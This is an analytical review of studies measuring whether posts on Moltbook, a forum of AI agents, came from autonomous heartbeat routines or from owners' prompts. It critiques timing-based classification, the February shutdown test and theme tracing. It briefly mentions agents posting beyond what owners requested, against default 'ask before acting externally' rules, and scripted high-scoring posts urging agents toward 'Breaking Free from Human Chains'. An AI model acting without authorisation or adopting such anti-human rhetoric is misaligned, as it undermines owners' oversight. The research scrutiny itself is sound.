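An agent that posts during its heartbeat, the check of Moltbook it makes every four hours, should leave fairly even gaps between posts. Owners send messages whenever they like, so the posts they ask for should be unevenly spaced. Li therefore treats even gaps as a sign that an agent is running without its owner, and uneven gaps as a sign that a person is stepping in.

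The measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts ÷ mean gap

Gaps of 2, 4 and 6 hours between posts have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 1.6 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.41. Gaps of 12, 24 and 36 hours give the same CoV, because dividing by the mean puts fast and slow accounts on one scale. If all the gaps are equal, the CoV is zero.

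Li excluded comments because agents write them in reaction to what they read, which would obscure any posting schedule. A few accounts with enormous numbers of comments would also have distorted the results. Li dropped gaps between posts shorter than one second, as probable duplicates, and required at least five posts, which give four gaps.

| CoV | Class | Accounts | Share of classed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
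| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li calls accounts with a coefficient of variation (CoV) below 0.5 "autonomous" (15.3% of those classed) and accounts above 1.0, which post irregularly, "human-influenced" (54.8%). The median CoV was 1.08, just inside the "human-influenced" range, and the mean was 1.29.

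These percentages cover only the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts that had made at least five posts. The other 82% were not classified. The 54.8% is therefore 5,387 accounts, less than a tenth of all accounts, and the 15.3% is 1,510, less than 3%. Li warns that accounts with few posts may differ systematically from the rest.

The median "autonomous" account posted 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for the median "human-influenced" account. Li sees this as consistent with the heartbeat, but the heartbeat runs every four hours, which allows only six visits a day. Unless the autonomous accounts usually posted twice per visit, most of them were on a faster schedule, such as a cron job that an owner had set up.

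### How the shares moved with the window

The result depends heavily on which days the calculation covers. Li repeated it for three-day windows and found that 9.2% of accounts were "autonomous" from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February (just after the forum came back from its shutdown), and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. The two later figures are more than double the 15.3% for the full fourteen days.

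Some of this difference comes from the length of the window. Suppose an account posts every four hours for two days, stops for a week, and then resumes the same schedule for two more days. Its posts look perfectly regular in a window that covers only one of the two-day stretches, but its CoV over the whole period is about 3.0.

Li measured this effect by extending the window from ten days to fourteen. The longer window lowered the "autonomous" share by 4.7 percentage points, because accounts that had looked regular turned out to have breaks. New accounts raised it by 4.6 points, so the total barely changed. Of the 629 accounts classed as autonomous in the initial period, 474 (75.4%) never posted again. The share therefore partly reflects the accounts' age, since a new account has had little time to break its routine.

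### Which schedules count as regular

Simple arithmetic shows how known schedules would fare under these cut-offs. The examples that follow are illustrative calculations and don't come from Li's paper.

Suppose an agent wakes on a perfect schedule, every T hours, and posts on each visit with probability p, whatever it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution, which has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Multiplying both by T turns visits into hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean cancels T and the p underneath, which leaves:

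CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent's CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than 75% of its visits, and below 0.3 only if it posts on more than 91%. An agent that posts on half its visits has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95. Both count as mixed, even though no person has intervened in either case.

Moltbook's routine left posting optional. An agent that reads the feed and usually decides it has nothing to add exercises more discretion than one that posts every time, but only the agent that posts every time would count as "autonomous".

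Breaks in the schedule can push the long-run CoV above 1, which skipped visits alone can't do. Suppose an agent runs on a laptop that is open for eight hours a day, and posts every 30 minutes during that time. Each day has fifteen gaps of 0.5 hours and one of 16.5 hours. The mean gap is 1.5 hours, the standard deviation is about 3.87 hours, and the CoV is 2.58. The agent counts as very irregular, although its owner only opened and closed the laptop.

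Moltbook's own shutdown has a similar effect. Li says it lasted 44 hours, and the published method mentions no adjustment for it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, with one 44-hour gap between, would have a CoV between 1.02 and 1.51 if it made at least five posts within the fourteen days, depending on how many it made. Every such agent would count as "human-influenced", even though it followed its heartbeat exactly. The windows from 3 February onwards don't contain this gap, which may partly explain why their "autonomous" shares are so much higher.

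Other patterns produce misleading results in both directions:

| Posting pattern | Posts the owner asked for that day | CoV | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post each morning between eight and ten | All | Below 0.1 | Very regular |
| Scheduled posts every four hours for 80 hours, plus one dictated an hour after a scheduled post | 1 of 22 | 0.17 | Very regular |
| Every four hours, from a laptop open eight hours a day | None | 0.71 | Mixed |
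| Four posts at four-hour intervals, then a fifth after 28 hours | None | 1.04 | Irregular |
| Three posts a minute apart, repeated every four hours | None | 1.40 | Irregular |

The CoV describes a whole account, and an account can mix scheduled posts with requested ones. The dictated post in the table barely affects its account's CoV. If that post became famous, a reader who knew only that the account was "very regular" would probably assume, wrongly, that the post was scheduled.

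A five-post account provides little evidence. When the fifth post comes after 28 hours, one day offline has moved the account from the most regular class to an irregular one. An account with exactly five posts also can't be classed as "very irregular", because the CoV of its four gaps can't exceed 2.0.

A low coefficient of variation (CoV) in the intervals between posts is reasonable evidence of a routine, especially over many posts. It doesn't show that the agent chose to post, and the owner may even have put the finished text into a scheduled job. A high CoV is consistent with an owner who sends occasional requests, but a closed laptop, a burst of posts or a platform failure can also produce one.

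An operator can fake the pattern with a cron job, which keeps up four-hour intervals with no further effort once it is set up. Li argues that the pattern is hard to fake because maintaining it over dozens of posts takes sustained effort, which is true for someone who prompts an agent by hand. Li concedes in the paper's limitations that operators could schedule their prompts.

### The missing answer key

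Applying the cut-offs to accounts whose owners' messages are known would test them directly. Li acknowledges having no such accounts and proposes controlled experiments for later work.

Li compared timing with other possible signs of human involvement. One comparison used promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. Another used features of the owner's X account, such as having no followers. Neither set of signs was significantly associated with the timing classes. Cramér's V was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

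Li concludes that timing and content reflect different kinds of influence, since an owner can schedule advertisements or ask for philosophy on a whim. This may be right, but the same result would appear if uneven timing had little to do with owners. Because the comparison can't distinguish these explanations, Li relies mainly on the February shutdown for validation.

However, when Li sorted the posts into 158 groups by meaning, irregular accounts were concentrated in the advertising and spam groups. One group consisted of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from very irregular accounts. A person was very likely behind that campaign, but the posts look more like the work of a script than of 118 separate requests to an agent, so irregular timing seems to have been a sign of automation in this case.

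### Regular and irregular timing as unequal evidence

Lewis accepts that regular heartbeats are a meaningful sign of automation across a population, but objects to treating irregular timing as proof that an agent's activity was not automated: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An automated agent may run at irregular times because another service triggers it, it is retrying after hitting a rate limit, a laptop has shut down or the owner has run out of tokens.

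The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* had several of these problems. Their 20-minute schedule would give 504 sessions in a week, but each agent completed about 100 fewer. The researchers also sometimes restarted interrupted sessions at a higher or lower frequency than before. These restarts could make an agent's timing less regular, but a restart isn't a request for a particular post, so a person who causes uneven timing may have had no part in the decision to post.

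Lewis also has a much stricter regularity in mind than a CoV below 0.5. Her example is an account that posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week or more, which a human user is unlikely to do. Gaps of 2, 4 and 6 hours meet the 0.5 cut-off, but someone posting by hand could easily leave them. Regular timing is therefore decisive only when it is nearly exact and continues through the night, and even then it shows only that software is doing the posting.

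For a single famous post, it would be more useful to compare its time with the account's own schedule. If an account nearly always posts within a minute of the half-hour and the famous post appeared at 14:17, something other than the scheduled job probably triggered it. That could be an owner's message, or one of the retries or outside triggers on Lewis's list.

### Comments less than a second apart

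To show that an account is automated, Lewis looks for long, substantive comments posted too close together for anyone to have typed them. Her dataset has 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, with timestamps accurate to fractions of a second. Li's calculation can't detect this pattern because it leaves out comments and discards gaps of less than a second.

Her clearest example is eudaemon_0, an agent that wrote mostly about security and trust between agents. It made 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days. Of the 6,223 gaps between its comments, 48% were under five seconds and 18.8% were under one second. Two of its comments, 704 and 763 characters long, appeared 0.000872 seconds apart, though even a fast typist would need more than a minute to type either one.

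Ronin, an agent that wrote about building software, was less active, with 32 posts and 490 comments. Of the 521 gaps between these items, 225 were under five seconds, including 34 under one second, and the shortest was 0.441 seconds. Lewis also counted eleven bursts in which Ronin published three or more items within two seconds.

Lewis describes an agent called void_watcher that posted about an invented language. Three other agents commented on the post, and about three minutes later void_watcher replied to all three within 1.1 seconds. A person could use a script to send several prewritten comments together, but each of these replies dealt with the particular comment it answered, so nobody could have written them before the comments appeared. Lewis concludes that the most obvious explanation is that the agent wrote the replies in one run and sent them as a batch.

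That explanation is convincing, so a language model very likely wrote void_watcher's replies. Lewis makes a stronger claim, that the timing of her three agents rules out human puppeteering. It does rule out a person typing into the forum in real time, but an owner could still have noticed the new comments and told the agent to answer them. Three minutes is enough time to send that message, and the agent would then produce the same burst of replies.

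A standing instruction to reply to every comment would produce the same burst. The account eudaemon_0 seems to have followed some heavy routine of this kind. It averaged about 566 comments a day, although an early copy of Moltbook's skill file set a limit of 50. Either the forum wasn't enforcing the limit or someone had given the account unusual access, and in both cases the standard four-hour check is unlikely to explain so much activity. Lewis notes that the agent's main subject was close to its ordinary job, building a security tool for its owner. So the owner may have had a reason to want it active on the forum, but we can't tell from the timestamps whether they asked for it.

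A burst is also evidence of automation only for the items in it. On 28 January, an agent called Dominus published a much-discussed post about whether it was conscious, and Lewis says the post's timing does not prove automation. Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another comment the same night, so software was clearly using the account by then. But an owner can dictate a post to an agent that also writes comments in bursts. Lewis makes a similar distinction for void_watcher, whose replies have a machine signature that its long essays lack.

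### Four accounts and a twelve-second gap

Timing is more informative when several accounts follow the same pattern. Li found that four accounts together wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected in the initial period (32.4%).

| Account | Comments | Share of collected comments |
|---|---|---|
| EnronEnjoyer | 46,074 | 11.4% |
| WinWard | 40,219 | 9.9% |
| MilkMan | 30,970 | 7.6% |
| SlimeZone | 14,136 | 3.5% |

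On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented. The median gap between their comments on the same post was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Between 97% and 99% of the posts the four commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. They commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with the usual 2.4 hours. Li infers that one operator was running a script that went through new posts and commented from each account in turn.

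Of these accounts' comments with readable timestamps, 99.8% were from 5 February. Li treats this as a sign of a deliberate flood, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that commenting across the whole forum peaked between 4 and 6 February. The gaps between the accounts' comments later shrank to a tenth of a second or less, which Li interprets as a switch from working through posts in sequence to sending comments in batches. The four accounts made very few comments after 5 February.

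The evidence for scripting is strong, but the evidence for a single operator is weaker. Separate scripts that all watched the list of new posts could also reach the same post within seconds of each other. Li also found that comments by each of the four accounts were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 against 0.258, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the single-operator theory. Li suggests that there were several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

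The 32% is a share of only the comments that Li collected. Agents posted about 3.86 million comments in the full fourteen days. The four accounts' 131,399 comments would be 3.4% of that total, though these accounts may have written more that Li did not collect.

The CoV classes would not show any of this because they use only posts. Comparing the timestamps of different accounts on the same threads reveals the coordination. It suggests that someone set up a standing arrangement, whether or not a language model wrote each comment.

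### Later tests and uses

Zerhoudi and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the cut-offs. They calculated the CoV for posts, comments and both together for the 100 most active accounts still running in early March. Ninety-nine were well above 0.7, the threshold they set for "irregular". Yet these accounts were plainly automated, with median gaps of less than four minutes. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

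Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the gaps could come from a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate and the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps is 1. The real gaps were far more concentrated near zero than this process predicts, with 26.1% of the 545,833 gaps under one second. They conclude that the accounts work in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, and take this irregularity as a sign of software.

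This differs from Li's test because it includes comments and covers only extremely active accounts, but it shows that a fully automated account can have a high CoV. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the bursts to scripts that don't read what they reply to, whereas Lewis attributes similar bursts to agents that read a thread, write several replies and send them at once. Timestamps can't distinguish between these explanations, but the text of the replies can help, as it did with void_watcher's.

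*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) also used burst timing as a sign of automation, in a marketplace where AI agents offer jobs to people. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, and 16 consecutive gaps were under two minutes. The study looked for reused templates and automatic callback addresses as well, and warned that posts sent through a programming interface do not necessarily come from an autonomous AI.

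*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) describes a Moltbook account that made 6,384 posts in fifteen days in spring 2026, or one every 3.4 minutes. Cha and Kim treated this volume as evidence of automation but declined to classify any account as a bot. The median account made only seven posts, which gives six intervals for calculating a coefficient of variation (CoV).

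In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts. They reused the cut-off of 1.0 to check that accounts under direct human control weren't driving the results. It flagged 2,142 agents, or 20.1% of the whole sample, but only about 39% of the sample had the three posts that the calculation required. Among those roughly 4,200 agents, about 51% posted irregularly by this measure, which is fairly close to Li's 54.8%. However, both studies cover the same forum and their dates overlap.

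Luo and colleagues also tried a test with four warning signs:

- less than 10% of posts between midnight and eight in the morning
- a silence of more than twelve hours
- unusually uneven numbers of posts from hour to hour
- more than 90% of posts at weekends

The test flagged the 942 agents that showed at least three of these signs, less than half as many as the CoV flagged. Without known cases, no one can tell which result is closer to the truth. The test also applied US Eastern Time to everyone. Midnight to eight in the morning in New York is one in the afternoon to nine in the evening in Beijing, so if an owner in China prompted an agent after lunch, the agent would appear to post through the night.

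The same problem affects a broader measure in the study. Luo and colleagues found that posts were spread almost evenly over the hours of the day, scoring 0.984 where 1 is perfectly even, and took this as evidence of mostly automated posting. But the score combines posts from thousands of agents. If their owners lived in enough different time zones, posts they requested by hand during the day could also be spread over all 24 hours.

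Pooling can also hide a rhythm. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour cycle across 220,461 events from 63.5 hours of the forum's first week. On a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (all events at the same point in the cycle), the events scored 0.0308. With so many events, even this small departure from zero was statistically significant, but Eziz judged it too weak to indicate a shared four-hour rhythm in practice.

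Agents could still have had heartbeats. Each agent's four-hour interval starts from its own last visit, so thousands of regular agents could be spread evenly over the cycle, leaving no visible pattern in their combined activity. Eziz makes the same point and notes that the heartbeats of individual accounts weren't observable in the data.

In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) applied the idea to accounts outside Moltbook that launch cryptocurrency tokens. They cite Li for the link between regular timing and scheduled operation, but describe regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior". Their data identify digital wallets, and a wallet's launch times don't show whether a person, a company or an AI agent decided to launch a token.

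## The February 2026 shutdown and the origins of famous posts

Li had no accounts with known owner messages to check the timing classes against, but the February shutdown seemed to offer another check. Moltbook closed after the database leak, and its operators cancelled every agent's old key before it reopened. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged but that affects two groups differently, much as a treatment would. Li also uses the shutdown to argue that people were behind the forum's most famous themes, including its religion and its talk of machine consciousness.

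### The test and its result

When an agent's key stops working, its heartbeat still fires, but Moltbook rejects its requests until it has a new key. Li reasons that an owner who often tells an agent what to post will soon notice the failure and fix it, while an owner who leaves the agent to its heartbeat may not look for days. If irregular posting is a sign that an owner often prompts the agent, accounts that post irregularly should be overrepresented among the first to return.

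Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing (a CoV above 1.0), compared with 36.9% overall. Li doesn't give the number of agents in the early group, but the published chi-square value of 551.76 implies about 550 at most. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large in a group of that size.

The difference could still have several causes. The reset required every owner to act, including those whose agents ran entirely on heartbeats. One owner might read about the restart, install the new key within the hour and never suggest a subject. The agent's next post would come from Moltbook's routine but count as an early return. Another owner might dictate every post but be travelling, and reconnect the agent three days later. The test measures how quickly owners noticed the restart, not whether they dictated posts. The two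 are probably somewhat related, because people who write their agents' posts have to look at the forum. But owners with something to sell also have a reason to pay attention. Promotional content rose from 20.1% of posts before the breach to 28.0% after the restart, which Li attributes to advertisers reconnecting fastest.

Li also gives the opposite explanation for the aftermath. The share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and Li attributes this to heartbeat agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and so resumed before their owners did. Both observations could be true, since the first six hours could be mostly irregular and the next three days more regular, but the explanations conflict because one has the irregular agents returning first and the other has the regular agents returning first. The second explanation also conflicts with the reset, which covered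 all agents' keys according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. The order of return is weak evidence for the timing classes if either order can count as support for them.

The shutdown also biases the comparison because it left a long gap in the record of every account that came back. That gap alone can make a perfectly regular agent count as irregular. Accounts that posted only before the shutdown, or joined after it, have no such gap. The early group could therefore look more irregular than the rest even if no owner had dictated anything. Classifying accounts only by their posts from before the shutdown would remove this effect.

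### How long Moltbook was offline

Li dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours, but gives its length as 44 hours. The start date in the methods section is probably a day early, because a start at 17:35 on 1 February would make the outage 43 hours and 50 minutes long, and Li's introduction gives 1 February as the date. Wiz's timeline also fits the later date better, since its researchers first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January and edited a live post after that. The error matters because Li used the 31 January time to sort posts into "before" and "after".

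Even a 44-hour outage is hard to find in other records of the forum:

- In a separate crawl, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found 7,899 posts from 2 February, a day that falls entirely within the outage on either start date. That is 39% of all the posts they collected.
- Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, describe an archive with posts for every one of 78 days from 27 January.
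- Eziz, using an early copy of that archive, counted 38,166 posts between the morning of 31 January and the early hours of 2 February. Only the comments were missing, so Eziz concluded that the forum as a whole had not stopped.
- *MoltNet* (2026), which merges several collections of Moltbook data, lists four that cover 2 February.
- Li's own data include 101 comments from 2 February by the four accounts that later flooded the forum.

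Comments seem to have stopped for a time. Gautam and colleagues began collecting them only on 2 February, which could explain some of the gap in their archive, but Price and colleagues also have none for 1 February. The site was probably down for a while too, since VKTR describes it as temporarily offline. But posting does not appear to have stopped for 44 hours.

This undermines the test's starting point. If agents could post on 2 February, the six hours after 13:25 on 3 February were not their first opportunity, and the agents active in those hours were not necessarily the first to return. A better test would count from when each agent's old key stopped working, but Li doesn't establish when that was. Agents that posted throughout would also lack the long gap described above, so that bias would affect only the accounts that fell silent.

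### Two versions five days apart

The 36.9% baseline in Li's 12 February version doesn't match the rest of that version, in which 54.8% of classed accounts are irregular. The baseline comes from Li's 7 February version, which classed 2,877 of 7,807 accounts as irregular. The later version covers five more days, requires more posts per account, and leaves comments out of the timing calculation. Li describes leaving out comments as a change from the preliminary analyses.

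| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Accounts | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed for a timing class | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classed | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Irregular (CoV above 1.0) | 36.9% | 54.8% |
| Irregular in the first six hours | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Threads with more comments, on average | Those started by regular accounts | Those started by irregular accounts |
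| Link between timing and other signals | Significant but weak | Not significant |

The shutdown result, including its chi-square value, is the same in both versions, so Li seems not to have recalculated it for the new classes. The early group's 87.7% would still be well above 54.8%, but the two figures come from different methods, and the new rules would probably change the early group's share too. Li names a public repository for the code and data, and rerunning the test with the later classes would show how much of the difference remains.

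Changing the rules also reversed the finding about which threads drew more comments. On 7 February, threads started by regular accounts drew more than those started by irregular accounts (an average of 24.8 against 21.8), and Li suggested that agents preferred to engage with autonomous content. On 12 February, the irregular accounts' threads drew more (24.31 against 14.68), and Li suggested that people had written posts to attract replies. Both differences were statistically significant. Results that depend this much on the data and the rules are weak evidence of what agents prefer.

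The versions also differ on whether other evidence supports the timing classes. In the abstract of the first, Li wrote that the timing signal "converges with independent content, ownership, and network indicators". Owners with no followers on X, whom Li suspected of using throwaway accounts, owned 18.3% of the most regular accounts and 28.5% of the least regular. On a scale from 0 to 1, an index of human influence, based on signs such as promotion and phrases about completed tasks, was 0.057 for the most regular accounts and 0.118 for the least regular. In the second version, neither ownership nor content was significantly associated with the timing classes (P = 0.42 and 0.20, respectively; Cramér's V = 0.04 for both).

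These links were already weak in the first version, where the timing classes explained about 3% of the variation in the content index. Li reported a Cramér's V of 0.11 for ownership, but the standard formula gives about 0.05 if all 7,807 accounts were in the test. That is barely higher than the later 0.04, so the link with ownership was probably never strong enough to help classify an account.

The change in the content result is harder to interpret because Li also changed the measure. In the first version, a language model had scored every post. Li had no such scores for the longer dataset and used simple word patterns instead, a cruder measure that could have missed a real link. The 12 February text still contains parts of the older account, including the claim that agreement with the timing signal "suggests validity". Li acknowledges preparing the study in under three weeks with extensive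 help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

That leaves the shutdown test, which still uses the old classes and uncertain dates, so it can't carry much weight until someone repeats it.

### Six themes and their first authors

Li's most striking claim is that "no viral phenomenon originated from a clearly autonomous agent". To reach it, Li traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the forum. For each theme, Li searched the posts and comments for a list of keywords, took the earliest match and looked up its author's timing class. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. The results in the 12 February version were:

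| Theme | First match (UTC) | First author's timing | Share before | Share after | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53 times | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Not given | Not given | 2.48 times | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism (the lobster religion) | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88 times | Likely human-seeded |
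| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (CoV 0.881) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22 times | Likely human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not given | Too few posts to class | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93 times | Platform-suggested |
| Secret languages | Not given | Too few posts to class | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55 times | Mixed |

On 7 February, Li's rule classed a theme as "likely human-seeded" only if its first author had a CoV above 1.0. The 12 February rule also includes themes whose share more than halved after the restart, which moved hostility to humans from "mixed" to "likely human-seeded". The new abstract attributes four of the six themes to accounts with irregular timing, but only three of the first authors had irregular timing.

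Under the alternative condition, all four themes that Li judged human-seeded qualify on the fall alone, so the first author's timing doesn't affect any verdict. The rule's only verdicts are human-seeded, platform-suggested and mixed, so it can't classify a theme as started by the agents themselves.

Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and Li attributes the fall in the "my human" theme to a temporary disruption of those suggestions. But Li takes smaller falls in consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency as signs that people had stopped promoting those themes. The themes' shares of posts alone don't support one explanation over the other.

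### Keywords, first posts and falling shares

Some of the keywords are very broad. The list for consciousness includes "awareness" and "existence", and the list for hostility to humans includes "obsolete" and "humans are". A post about obsolete software would match the second list, and so would one that began "humans are kind to us". The first post Li matched for consciousness was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so it may not have been a claim to be conscious.

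The broad lists may still give roughly the right totals. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used their own keywords in *Agents in the Wild* and found that 12.88% of posts in the forum's first nine days were about consciousness and agency and 0.47% were hostile to humans. Both figures are close to Li's for the period before the breach. They also found that friendly posts about humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1, so the hostile theme was uncommon despite its fame.

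The choice of search terms matters far more for cryptocurrency. Li searched for "crypto", three token names and a couple of general terms, and found that the theme faded after the restart. Gautam and colleagues used a wider set of patterns and classed 64.1% of posts between 27 January and 14 April as related to cryptocurrency. Their patterns probably catch some false matches, but a theme that common is very unlikely to have depended on a few people who lost interest in early February. Agents may have moved on to tokens that weren't on Li's list.

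The first author to raise a theme also may not be the reason it spread. Price and colleagues found only four posts from 28 January, the day of Li's first match for consciousness, so there was little competition to be first that day. Li doesn't test whether later authors had read the first post. Platformer reported a rival explanation from Scott Alexander, who noted that Claude models have a documented tendency to drift into talking about consciousness with each other. Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on Claude. If they reached the subject separately, we can't infer anything about the others from when the first account posted.

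Li also judges the founding posts by their style. The one for Crustafarianism announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li takes its deliberate absurdity and specific numbers as signs of human writing. Language models easily produce such text, so the owner's account, discussed later with the individual cases, is better evidence.

The falling shares are even weaker evidence, because the forum's population changed so much. Li counted 37,130 authors who first posted after the initial period, more than all the authors before them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that 73,750 agents first posted on 9 February. Gautam and colleagues count 371,085 posts that day, more than Li's total for two weeks, though Zerhoudi and colleagues report a much lower daily peak of 148,897. On any of these counts, newcomers could reduce an old theme's share of posts even if its original authors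 kept posting as before. For example, if a forum has 40 hostile posts among 10,000 one week and 40 among 60,000 the next, their share falls to a sixth of what it was.

Li's two versions show how much the result depends on when the data end. Both give hostility to humans a share of 0.43% before the breach. In the first version, with data to 5 February, the share afterwards was 0.14%, or 3.05 times lower. In the second, with data to 10 February, it was 0.06%, or 7.22 times lower. There was no shutdown between those dates, so the extra decline must have another cause. Adding the same five days changed the result for secret languages from a slight rise after the breach to a share 1.55 times lower. With another week of data, that theme might have passed the threshold and been labelled "likely human-seeded" without any new evidence about who wrote the posts.

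Li also notes that 91% of the matches across the six themes were top-level posts rather than replies, and takes this as a sign that people injected the themes instead of agents spreading them in conversation. However, Li set out to collect every post but obtained only 11.6% of the comments, so replies are heavily underrepresented. For consciousness, 88.3% of the 14,783 matches were top-level posts, but the true share would be about 47% if the missing comments mentioned the subject as often as the collected ones. Moltbook's own routine also invited agents to write top-level posts, so a heartbeat could produce them without any message from an owner.

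### What the tracing leaves standing

None of the six themes traces back to a clearly regular poster. That finding still holds, but it covers only four authors, because the other two had posted too little to classify. Regular accounts were also a minority, so four classified accounts picked at random would include no regular one about 29% of the time under the classes in Li's first version, and about 51% of the time under those in the second. The result is therefore unsurprising even if timing has no connection with who starts a famous theme.

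It also falls far short of proving that people wrote the posts. Li states that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", but the tracing contains no such prompt. The first account to post about consciousness had irregular timing, which a closed laptop or the shutdown itself could have caused. Price and colleagues studied almost the same days and made no claims about who was behind the posts, because public traces can't show whether a human prompted an agent or the agent acted on its own.

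The evidence of staging is better for some of the forum's most prominent posts, and it doesn't depend on the CoV. Zhang and colleagues list the four highest-scoring posts in their data, three of which urge agents towards awakening or autonomy. One of the three, titled "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", had a score of 719,000. The three posts came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, three of the four accounts whose comments often appeared seconds apart on the same threads. Someone had very probably set up scripts for these accounts, though a language model may still have written the text. The scores may be as artificial as the comments, since Moltbook's votes were easy to manipulate.

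## Comparing posts with the instructions agents were given

A post's text can also be evidence of where it came from. An agent had usually read several files of instructions before it wrote anything on Moltbook, so a post that repeats or follows a line in one of them may well have come from that line. Some of these lines are so broad that an agent following them would seem to have chosen the subject itself.

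### Suggested topics and default characters

Moltbook's skill file suggested subjects for posts. Li quotes three: how the agent had helped its owner that day, a hard problem it wanted help with, and what life as an agent is like. The forum also urged agents to take part. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues quote the lines "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up".

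OpenClaw's default files give a new agent a character. The *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and includes the instruction "Have opinions". The *IDENTITY template* is a short form for the agent's name and style, with "ghost in the machine?" as one possible answer to what kind of creature the agent is. *BOOTSTRAP.md* is a script for the agent's first conversation with its owner. An early version (Steinberger, 2025) began with "You just woke up. Time to figure out who you are." Steinberger had rewritten the templates in December 2025 so that new agents would start "with spark, not corporate drone energy".

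| Line | File | A post it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| "share something you helped your human with today" | Moltbook's skill file | An affectionate story about the owner |
| "ask for advice on a tricky problem" | Moltbook's skill file | A request to other agents for help |
| "start a discussion about AI/agent life" | Moltbook's skill file | An essay on memory loss or consciousness |
| "be the friend who shows up" | Moltbook's instructions | A welcome to newcomers |
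| "You're becoming someone" | SOUL.md | A reflection on the agent's identity |
| "Have opinions" | SOUL.md | A blunt attack on a popular view |
| "Time to figure out who you are" | BOOTSTRAP.md | An announcement that the agent has woken up and chosen a name |

S1nth's first post, which its owner apparently requested without giving a subject, fits several of these lines. In it, S1nth claims to have chosen its own name. OpenSkyNet's *BOOTSTRAP.md Template*, a copy of the older script under another project's name, has the agent say that it just came online and then settle its name and nature with the owner. The post also has the word "Opinions" in its title, and S1nth also wrote "Apparently we can just... have opinions now? Wild." OpenClaw offers owners a ready-made prompt for rewriting SOUL.md that includes "You have opinions now. Strong ones."

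These matches don't prove that S1nth had read those exact lines. The copies of SOUL.md quoted here date from July and November 2026, and the ready-made prompt is undated. However, Steinberger's note on the December 2025 rewrite describes a SOUL.md that, like the later copies, contrasts genuine with performative help, so some of the wording is older than Moltbook.

The date also affects how much a claim like S1nth's shows. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* included the instruction "Do not choose, invent, or suggest a name for yourself." An agent that named itself in January was more or less following its instructions, but one that did so under the November template would be going against them, unless its owner had invited it to choose.

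Other default lines discourage unrequested posts. An early version of AGENTS.md listed "Sending emails, tweets, public posts" among the things to ask about first. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* still had "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." By November, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* let agents post freely at the user's request but required them to ask before public actions "the user did not request". An agent might treat its owner's original request to join Moltbook as permission for everything it does there. If it doesn't, a self-initiated post would break one of its own rules. A log of such a post with these lines still in the agent's files would be stronger evidence of initiative than the same post from an agent whose owner had removed them.

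### Searching for the suggested phrases

Li estimated how often agents took up Moltbook's three suggestions by searching 226,938 posts for related phrases.

| Suggestion | Examples of phrases searched for | Matching posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a human | "helped my human", "my human asked" | 755 | 0.33% |
| A tricky problem | "tricky problem", "stuck on", "need advice" | 1,720 | 0.76% |
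| AI or agent life | "agent life", "being an AI" | 3,110 | 1.37% |
| All three | | 5,585 | 2.46% |

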